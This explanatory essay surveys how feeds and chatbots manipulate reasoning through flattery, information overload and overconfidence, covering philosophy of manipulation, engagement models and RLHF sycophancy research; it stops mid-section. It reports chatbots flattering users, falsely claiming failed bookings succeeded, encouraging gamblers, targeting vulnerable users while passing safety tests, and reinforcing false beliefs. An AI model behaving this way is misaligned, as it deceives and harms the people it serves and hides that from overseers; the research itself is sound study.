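# How digital systems manipulate human reasoning through flattery, overwhelming stimuli and overconfidence

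## What manipulation of reasoning means, and the three routes it takes

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or misusing their reasoning instead of giving them good reasons. It is called epistemic manipulation when it acts on what the person believes or how sure they are. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied everyday manipulation for its own sake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), and worries about technology have driven much of the recent interest. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) traces the public concern to 2016, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal began to emerge. Critics accused the data firm of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their "inner demons". The concern now extends to feeds, bots and chatbots, including those whose makers did not intend to mislead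 anyone.

Such systems can exploit the limits of reasoning by three routes. One is flattery, which here means unwarranted praise of a person or their work. It is a form of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user beyond what the facts warrant. In April 2025, a Reddit user described pitching a gag business idea, selling "shit on a stick", to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*.

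Another route is to give people more information than they can evaluate. A voter might ask a chatbot about a tax proposal and get forty figures in five minutes. If checking each figure takes 15 minutes, checking them all would take ten hours, so she accepts most of them on trust. An endless feed also gives its reader more than they can check.

The third route exploits people's excess confidence in their own judgement. For example, a man who is sure he can spot fake accounts might catch two clumsy ones and assume everyone else he meets online is a real person. Nobody tells him about the fakes he missed, so his record looks perfect to him.

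### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Rational persuasion offers people reasons that they can examine and reject. Coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, so a mugging victim who hands over the wallet is still reasoning well. Susser and colleagues point out that in both cases the target usually knows what is going on.

Deception means causing someone to believe something that the deceiver thinks is false. Most of the writers discussed here treat it as a special case of manipulation, because it is also possible to manipulate people with the truth. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend from flying by talking about recent plane crashes that really happened. A feed can mislead people in the same way through its selection of items, even if every item is accurate.

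Researchers use these terms differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change belief or behaviour and treats manipulation as a harmful subset of it. Manipulation contrasts with *rational* persuasion under either usage, but the distinction is hard to apply in cases like the voter with her forty figures. The study cites large experiments by Hackenburg and others in which the factual richness of a chatbot's answers did more to persuade people than personalisation or a bigger model did. Such an answer looks like good argument if the facts are true and relevant, but it looks like manipulation if it works because nobody could check it. Measuring whether people changed their minds doesn't show which of the two happened.

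### Four accounts and one feed

A thought experiment from Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) is a good test for theories of manipulation. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. It measures interest by viewing time and clicks. The engineer does not foresee that, after some training, the algorithm will show users of all political views videos urging insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns, because both sympathisers and horrified viewers keep watching.

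Whether the feed bypasses reason depends on what "bypass" means. If it means working the way people imagine subliminal advertising does, the feed doesn't bypass reason, because viewers see the videos and could stop watching. Hardly any everyday manipulation would meet that standard. If it means any non-rational influence, the feed does bypass reason, but so do graphic warnings about smoking and a smart suit at a job interview, which few people would call manipulative.

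Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering people's decisions by exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. Users of the feed know that software picks the videos but can't easily find out why it picked a particular one, so the influence is at least partly hidden. The definition still doesn't cover the feed, because it requires intent and nobody aimed at the result. It also has trouble with tactics that work openly, such as a teenager's nagging for a phone. Susser and colleagues reply that overt tactics like this are usually failed attempts at covert ones, which seems a stretch for nagging.

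Trickery accounts fit the feed better. On these accounts, manipulating someone means inducing a faulty mental state in them, which may be a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to its object, or too much attention to something that matters little. The feed plainly produces the last of these. But some philosophers add that the manipulator must regard the state as faulty. On that definition the feed again doesn't count as manipulation, because neither the engineer nor the algorithm has any view of the user's mental state.

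Pressure accounts are the poorest fit. They treat manipulation as a push that falls short of coercion, such as sulking or emotional blackmail, but a viewer can leave an autoplaying video with almost no penalty. These accounts better explain subscriptions that take a minute to start and an afternoon to cancel. The philosopher Robert Noggle has tried to combine trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. He counts acting against one's own better judgement as one kind of mistake. His definition would cover a familiar case from *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), in which people stay on a platform when they do not want to and put off doing the laundry.

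### Whether a system without intent can manipulate

The feed is one example of a wider disagreement about what counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues divide the question into four criteria (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find a difficulty with each.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Suppose that at each moment a recommender observes the user's state *s*, chooses posts *a* and receives a reward *r*, such as minutes watched. If training maximises the sum of rewards over a long period, the recommender can increase that sum by changing the user's later states so that the user is easier to keep watching. Formally, an incentive exists when a causal path leads from the system's action to its reward *through* the user's state. A system with this incentive may not act on it, because training may never find the tactic.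 A system can also manipulate people without this incentive. For example, a language model can copy manipulative talk from the novels in its training data.

*Intent* is meant to pick out the systems that reliably act on such incentives. Carroll and colleagues attribute it to a system whose behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about machine minds and does not excuse designers. Intent is hard to test for because the available definitions require knowing what the system predicts will follow from its actions, which nobody can determine for most language models. Without an intent requirement, however, a system that tried a harmful, covert tactic once, at random, while exploring its options would count as a manipulator.

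Carroll and colleagues think *covertness* is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows of an influence is either persuaded, if they assent to it, or coerced, if they don't. The parent of the nagging teenager is a counterexample, because the parent is neither persuaded nor coerced. It is also unclear whether what must be hidden is the algorithm's existence, how it chooses, or what it was trained to do. Asking people whether they noticed an influence is a poor test of covertness, because the question itself encourages them to say yes.

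To judge whether a feed harms someone, we have to compare how they fare with how they would have fared under some alternative, and there is no obvious alternative to choose. It might be a chronological feed, a rival's feed, or no platform at all. Some researchers avoid this problem by counting all deliberate influence as manipulation, but that definition includes software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster.

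Several philosophers would drop the requirement of intent and still say that the Instagram feed manipulates. Without that requirement, a definition risks counting too much as manipulation. In the Cardiff essay's example, Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who resembles his former partner and suddenly has a strong desire to drink. The sight bypasses his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. The essay proposes that an influence is manipulative only if its tendency to bypass reasoning helps explain why it is there. This excludes the stranger, who was not there because of any effect on Daniel's reasoning. The feed meets the condition, since it shows those videos partly because they hold the attention of people who would not have chosen them on reflection.

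Klenk (2024) reaches a similar verdict in *Rethinking Manipulation*, which defines manipulation as purposeful influence whose method is not explained by an aim to show people their reasons. YouTube's "watch next" algorithm fits this definition because its purpose is to keep viewers watching, and its choice of video does not depend on whether they have reason to watch it. Klenk concedes that the definition may count too much generative AI as manipulative.

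These functional accounts seem the most promising because they explain the difference between the feed and the stranger without guessing at anyone's state of mind.

*(Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read "These functional accounts are the most promising, since they explain the difference between the feed and the stranger without guessing at anyone's state of mind." Several repeat mentions above of Susser, Carroll and Akbulut and their colleagues also lack their markers, S8, S5 and S2.)*

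They also suit chatbots. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that manipulative patterns in conversation can come from a company's pursuit of engagement or arise from training that was not designed to produce them. Whether manipulation also takes away people's autonomy is a separate question. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, holds that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs empirical proof.

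### The human limits involved

People have limited attention, so they can check only a few claims and must trust or ignore the rest. They also tend to look for cases that fit what they already believe. Someone who suspects that a diet works remembers the friends who lost weight on it, and an agreeable chatbot will provide more success stories if asked.

Manipulation can also exploit people's wish to think well of themselves. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer, even when they recognised the praise as insincere. This complicates the hidden-influence account, because flattery apparently doesn't have to be hidden to work.

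Overconfidence takes three forms, and a person can show one without the others. Suppose the man who hunts for fake accounts sorts 100 accounts into people and bots and gets 70 right. If he thinks he got 90 right, that is overestimation. If he ranks himself in the top tenth of users when half of them did better, that is overplacement. If he is 95% sure of each verdict, that is overprecision, and he is poorly calibrated because his confidence exceeds his accuracy.

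A single stimulus can be overwhelming if it is exaggerated enough. The ethologist Nico Tinbergen found that animals often respond more strongly to an exaggerated imitation than to the real thing, and he called such imitations supernormal stimuli. Mishra recounts in *Irresistible by Design* that an oystercatcher would ignore its own small speckled eggs for a plaster one as big as the bird. In a 2010 book, Deirdre Barrett extended the idea to people, with examples including processed food, pornography, television and video games. Mishra extends it further, to the instant, countable approval of social media and the endless patience of chatbots. This last step is an argument by analogy, since nobody has compared a chatbot with a friend as cleanly as Tinbergen could compare two eggs.

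### How the systems work

A recommender system gathers candidate posts or videos, predicts how likely the user is to click on, watch or reply to each, and puts those with the highest scores first. It then records what the user does and adjusts its predictions. The system uses this recorded behaviour, called engagement, as a proxy for what the user wants.

A bot is an account run by software. It posts, replies or follows other accounts on a schedule or in response to what others write, often under a human name and photograph. One operator can run many bots, which makes a single opinion look widely shared.

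Persuasive technology changes behaviour through the interface. Autoplay starts the next video before the viewer decides to watch it, endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, and notifications prompt people to return. B. J. Fogg, who named the study of such technology "captology", excluded deception and coercion from his definition. Carroll and colleagues report that later researchers widened the definition to include systems that act against their users' interests.

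Chatbots begin as models that predict text. Developers then fine-tune them on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Companies also use other signals. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Because people can approve of answers that are inaccurate, training on their approval can encourage flattery.

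### What each kind of evidence can establish

A formal model can prove that, under its assumptions, a certain way of training rewards a system for changing the user, but it cannot show that any deployed system does so.

Controlled experiments can show cause and effect. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with a model that had a covert goal, while others read slanted information cards. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but the frequency of its manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success. Experimenters cannot ethically cause serious harm, however, and paid volunteers in a short session may not behave as they would at home.

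Field experiments are much less artificial because they change what real users see on a real platform. But they measure one change at one time, among people whose friends still use the ordinary version. Outside researchers also often need the company's permission, and companies have little reason to allow research that might embarrass them.

Case records can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update, its automated evaluations looked good and trial users liked the model. A few expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, then began withdrawing it within days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports from that period, including one in which the model praised someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. Such reports can show that a behavior occurs but not how often, because people post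 striking conversations rather than dull ones, and at least one user whose exchange VentureBeat described was only pretending to have delusions.

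## Models of systems trained on engagement and approval

The Instagram thought experiment illustrates how a system can come to exploit people without anyone intending it. Researchers have modeled this mathematically for feeds and chatbots, and have also trained chatbots on simulated users to see what the chatbots would learn.

### A feed that means well

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. When a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps, the host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. Platforms have the same problem because they infer what people want from what people do, an assumption economists call revealed preference. In the paper's model, the platform aims only to make users happy, but it can observe only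 how long they stay.

The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as what she really wants. She sees one item after another. Each item has a probability *p* of triggering the impulsive self, in which case she moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. An item is worth *v* to her on average while the reflective self wants more, and nothing after that. With every item she also gives up *W*, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing.

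A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and she gains *v* − *W* on each. After that she stays only as long as items keep triggering the impulsive self. This second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and she loses *W* on each. Adding the phases gives:

expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

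expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, the first phase lasts ten items and gives her a benefit of 5. Changing *p* affects only what happens afterwards.

| Chance that an item triggers the impulsive self (*p*) | Expected length of a visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 15 items | 0 |
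| 0.9 | 19 items | −4 |

A platform that raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 would see longer sessions and conclude that its users were happier, even though they had lost three-quarters of the benefit.

The 19-item session would never happen, though, because the reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It foresees a loss of 4, so she stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the value that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. Here that value is five-sixths. As *p* rose to five-sixths, engagement would climb steadily to 15 items. Beyond that point, it would drop to zero as the user went "cold turkey".

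She escapes because the model assumes she can predict what a visit will be worth to her. If she is overconfident about her willpower and thinks *p* is 0.5 when it is 0.9, she expects to gain 4 from each visit but loses 4 instead. She will keep coming back until she corrects her estimate, and her sessions really will last 19 items.

Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. Suppose the platform leaves *p* at 0.5 and finds content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, so that *q* rises from 0.9 to about 0.92. The session again grows from 11 items to 14, but now the benefit rises from 4 to 5.5. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish this change from the one that cut the benefit to 1.

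A higher *p* can be good for the user, because content that is hard to put down is often better. If *v* rises with *p*, say as 1.5 + 0.4*p*, the user's benefit is highest when *p* is 0.5. It is 6 there, compared with 5 when nothing triggers the impulsive self. But engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.9, where her benefit has fallen to zero.

More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must trigger her impulsive self more often, hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item, or both. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If no content triggers the impulsive self much and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is close to ideal for users.

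It is realistic to assume that platforms treat behaviour as preference. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a deployed video recommender, defends training on user feedback by saying that such signals "directly reflect real user preferences". In live tests, this training raised time spent in the app by about 0.3% and watch time by about 0.6%. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) disputes that feedback directly reflects preferences. It argues that clicks and views disproportionately come from quick emotional reactions, so a recommender trained on them mostly learns what people react to, which may differ from what they would choose on reflection.

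Interface choices change the same numbers in the model. Autoplay raises *p* because it makes the user less likely to stop and think, and thumbnails can raise it too. If each of five suggested videos has a 20% chance of triggering the impulsive self, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. A platform that maximises engagement will therefore tend to offer more suggestions than is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which it offers too few.

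A platform could survey people after their sessions to find out whether its content is more like crisps or salad. When *p* is larger than *q*, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, because the longest sessions consist mostly of items that the reflective self did not want. The platform could also count how many people have stopped visiting, which average session length does not measure.

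Users can try to correct the feed by ignoring what tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user whose reflective self decides whether to open an item and whose impulsive self decides how long to stay. Suppose that gossip holds her for ten minutes and a science video for two, but she gets more out of the science. To make science the better choice for a system that maximises viewing time, she must open the gossip less than one time in five. Each time she refuses, she gives up a little enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and the rest keep getting whatever maximises their viewing time. Shirali finds that even a signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to look.

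The two-self model leaves out habit, which may be a large part of why people overuse these platforms. It also assumes that only the reflective self's preferences are real, which is a philosophical choice. Someone could reasonably think that an evening of gossip is fine even if the reflective self wouldn't choose it.

### How training on approval amplifies agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on which answers people say they prefer, not on how long they keep using it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this training makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

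When a user expresses such a belief in a prompt, the chatbot has some probability of giving each possible answer before this training, and the reward model gives each answer a reward *r*. Training pushes the chatbot towards high rewards but penalises it for moving far from its original probabilities. The optimisation strength, *β*, sets the balance between the two. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(*βr*), or *e* to the power *βr*, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

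Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The theorem is then:

change in the agreement rate = Cov(*A*, exp(*βr*)) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the average of exp(*βr*), and both *Z* and the covariance are calculated over the chatbot's answers before training. So agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(*βr*) than correcting ones.

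Suppose the chatbot starts by agreeing 30% of the time, agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0, and *β* is 1. Training multiplies the weight of agreement by *e*, about 2.72, and leaves the weight of correction unchanged. The weights are then 0.82 for agreement and 0.70 for correction, so the chatbot agrees 54% of the time. The theorem gives the same answer. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72, or 0.36, and dividing it by *Z*, which is 1.52, gives a rise of 24 percentage points. Doubling *β* with the same rewards raises agreement to 76%.

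The effect of training depends heavily on how often the chatbot agrees with users to begin with. With the same rewards and a *β* of 1, a chatbot that agrees only 1% of the time rises to just under 3% after training. A chatbot that reliably gives the right answer whatever the user believes is therefore fairly safe, at least under moderate training.

Training amplifies a bias already present in the rewards. With human feedback, that bias comes from the raters. In the usual reward model, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' scores. A difference of 1 means that raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. To measure rater bias on a prompt, Shapira and colleagues pair agreeing answers with correcting ones and average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. They prove that, if raters' choices fit the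 usual model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this number is above zero. If the fit is only rough, the bias has to exceed a margin that grows with the misfit.

Very light training can make a chatbot agree less even when raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons, and the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly below zero because near-certain losses count heavily. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement a little. Stronger training would increase it, because it discards the grovelling answers and keeps the ordinary agreeing ones. If all the correcting answers score the same, a *β* of 1 would raise agreement from 30% to about 37%.

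Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be worse when users rate answers to their own prompts, as they do with thumbs-up buttons.

The researchers also measured how often existing reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions, mostly factual, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the chatbot's, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with three open reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts and correction on the majority, which is less alarming than the theorem alone might suggest. When the researchers sampled several answers from a chatbot and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on the prompts where it had scored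 higher and fell on the others.

The three reward models have at most about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The two sets of answers came from a chatbot given different instructions for each set, so the agreeing answers may have scored well partly because they sounded warmer or more certain.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five other reward models and counted how often a model that had picked the right answer switched when the user suggested a wrong one. The rate ranged from about 12% to 87%, depending on the model and the set of questions.

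*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human judgements and found that the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This counts against the simple explanation that raters teach chatbots to flatter everyone. But it is compatible with the theorem, which requires only a bias towards agreement on some prompts for training to amplify agreement on those prompts.

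Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

*λ* = (1/*β*) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀)

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(*βr*) over agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the average over correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is necessary. In the worked case *λ* is 1, which cancels the reward for agreement and leaves the chatbot agreeing 30% of the time, as it did before. Of all the chatbots that agree no more than the original, this one is the closest to what training would otherwise have produced, so the penalty should sacrifice little of what else the training taught.

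In practice, the penalty needs software that can recognise agreement, even tacit agreement, and identify which of the user's beliefs are false. The penalty also does nothing about the original 30%, and Shapira and colleagues have not trained a chatbot with it. *One Bias After Another* tested a related correction, which removes the part of a reward model's internal representation that tracks agreement. This cut one model's rate of switching from 36.5% to 16% on one set of questions, but raised a different model's rate from 75.6% to 88.7% on another set.

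### Chatbots that learned whom to exploit

A chatbot that knows something about its users can treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. A second language model played each user and scored the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. The main chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these examples, then collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process.

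The simulated users talked to a therapy chatbot about habits such as gambling, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something risky, or raised political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to encourage the gamblers and to agree with political views, however extreme. The booking tool kept returning an error that users could not see, and users gave low ratings when they were told about it. So the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to question the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

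In these first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for people seeking therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore added users who gave good ratings to good advice. The chatbot saw a profile of each user, presented as its memory of them. Vulnerable users' profiles included traits that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice. This earned better ratings than treating everyone the same, which would have led one group or the other to rate it lower.

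The chatbot can also identify vulnerable users by cues unrelated to gullibility. In further tests, half the users were vulnerable. In one, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red and leave alone those who liked blue. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. People who don't reward bad advice can therefore still receive it when the system can't clearly tell the groups apart.

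Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none in the version with 2% vulnerable users. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores without reducing the harm much, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Having another language model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them worked somewhat better. But in the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to catch.

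Williams and colleagues also had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. This reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes included plans to deceive them. It could be evidence of intent, which some definitions of manipulation require, but the researchers draw no firm conclusion because the written reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot reached its answer.

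The researchers chose the 2% figure as a setting, not as an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. They also wrote the instructions that made those users reward bad advice. They acknowledge that some situations are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that consistently fails and risky choices that leave users in a better mood. They argue that the result matters if a small minority of real people would give ratings like these, which seems plausible.

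Simulated users differ from real ones in other ways too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users were too cooperative and gave uniformly more positive feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated how often an AI agent succeeded with real Americans on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Generous ratings alone would not undermine the study by Williams and colleagues, because it used only the ranking of conversations. The study does depend on whether some real people would rank encouragement to gamble above honest advice, which research on how well agents complete tasks can't show.

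Meta has tried a milder version with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would give an answer a heart. OpenAI's April 2025 update used thumbs-up ratings in a similar way. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% when the prediction had a small weight in training and by 28% when the weight was three times as large. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases. The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly", and when training put too much emphasis on hearts, it closed conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Some appropriate refusals also got low predicted scores, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing them.

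None of this is targeted manipulation. Han and colleagues saw the heart as a reasonable sign of satisfaction, since people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. A critic could answer that people also return to things that aren't good for them. Still, the trial shows that ordinary users' approval is a strong enough signal to change a real chatbot's manner, though it made some of the chatbot's other qualities worse.

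### From mechanism to magnitude

The models show that ordinary training is enough to produce exploitation, but they do not measure how much occurs. The 14-item session and the 54% agreement rate come from illustrative inputs, and some other inputs would produce a trivial effect or none.

A survey could give a fairly direct estimate of the missing number, at least for feeds. In the two-self model, people see *p*/(1 − *p*) more items than they wanted to. If people who wanted ten items typically watched 14, *p* would be 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people about unwanted time in this way, but warn platforms against simply minimising it, because people who never visit would report none. The estimate would depend on people knowing how long they had meant to stay.

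## Models of how agreement produces false certainty

Training on approval can make a chatbot agree with its users more often. In two models from 2026, an agreeable chatbot makes even a user who reasons faultlessly, by Bayes' rule, certain of something false. When evidence arrives, she works out how much more likely that evidence would be if a hypothesis were true than if it were false, and multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by that ratio.

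### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a way of choosing examples. A user has seen some data *d*₀ and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, with a probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore *h*\* and reply with an example from the world. A sycophantic one draws its example *d*₁ from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the examples that would turn up if *h*\* were true. The user doesn't know this, so she updates as if the example came from the world:

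*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) / Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*′) *p*(*h*′ | *d*₀)

The sum in the denominator is the probability she gave to seeing *d*₁. It is also the probability that the chatbot shows her *d*₁, because she names hypotheses in proportion to her belief in them. To find her average belief after the exchange, we weight each possible updated belief by the probability of the example that produces it. The two sums cancel, and adding over all examples leaves *p*(*h* | *d*₀), her original belief. The examples appear exactly as often as she expected, whatever is true, so on average she learns nothing from them.

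Suppose she is 70% sure a diet works, and that 60% of dieters' stories would be successes if it worked and 40% if it didn't. There is a 70% chance that she tells the chatbot the diet works and a 30% chance that she tells it the diet doesn't. The chance that she gets a success story back is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. A success story raises her belief to 78% and a failure lowers it to 61%, so her average belief, weighted by the chance of each story, is still 70%. If the diet didn't work and the stories came from real dieters, her average belief would fall to about 68% after one story and keep falling with more.

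Individual users nevertheless grow surer. With enough examples, Bayes' rule favours whichever hypothesis best predicts the source of the examples. A user therefore approaches the truth if her examples come from the world, but approaches *h*\* if they come from *h*\*. Of 1,000 users who start out 70% sure that the diet works, about 700 will end up certain that it does and 300 certain that it doesn't, whether or not it works. This requires no confirmation bias, only that users are mistaken about where the examples came from.

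### The 2-4-6 experiment

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. Most guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested it with triples that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12. Wason's rule was "increasing numbers", so these triples fit it too and didn't reveal that the guess was too narrow.

Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers are even" and had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, supply the triples. Their 557 online participants saw 2-4-6 and then two more triples. After each triple, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers assigned them to five groups, each with different instructions for the chatbot.

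| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed even numbers from a random list | 29.5% |
| Showed triples that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about triples | 11.8% |
| Showed triples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game by default, with no instructions about praise or triples | 5.9% |

The difference between the random list and the default chatbot is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. The planned comparisons of discovery rates gave weaker evidence. In the most direct planned test of the theory's claim about discovery, triples that fitted the guess did not lead to significantly fewer discoveries than triples that broke it (*p* = 0.14). The default chatbot led to significantly fewer discoveries than the guess-breaking one,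 but only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.043).

Batista and Griffiths also argue that the default chatbot behaved like the one instructed to confirm. The two groups did not differ significantly in discovery or confidence. Their discovery rates also passed an equivalence test, but the test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default group's rate.

The results for confidence are clearer. Average confidence rose by 9.5 points when the triples fitted the guess and by 5.4 points with the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points when the triples didn't fit the guess and by 56.8 with the random list. Finding the rule doesn't explain this, because among people who never found it, confidence still rose by 10.5 points with confirming triples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones. Most of the difference between conditions comes from the drops in confidence. The default chatbot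 inflated confidence only a little, but it didn't give people the evidence that would have made them doubt a wrong guess.

Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since the praised group found the rule slightly more often than the default group. But each group had about a hundred people, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

More people dropped out of the random-list group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming triples. If the most confused people quit because of the random numbers, the group's discovery rate is too high. But even if the discovery figures also leave out that 16.1%, and all of them would have failed, the rate would still be about 25%.

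The experiment's implications outside the game are less clear. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on it and had nothing at stake. The guess "even numbers going up by two" is also only narrower than the true rule, so nobody came to believe anything outlandish. The default chatbot may have shown fitting triples because it treated a guess as a request for an example. Batista and Griffiths list this among the possible causes, along with training on human approval.

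### Twelve net confirmations

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a longer conversation. A user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in fact they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, saying "dangerous" with a probability equal to her belief that they are.
2. The chatbot looks up two new facts, each of which has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
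3. The chatbot reports one fact to her.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

With probability *π*, the chatbot replies sycophantically and reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. The chatbot has no goal of convincing her of anything in particular.

A delusional spiral is a conversation in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising. Chandra and colleagues call the spiral catastrophic if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the belief within 100 rounds.

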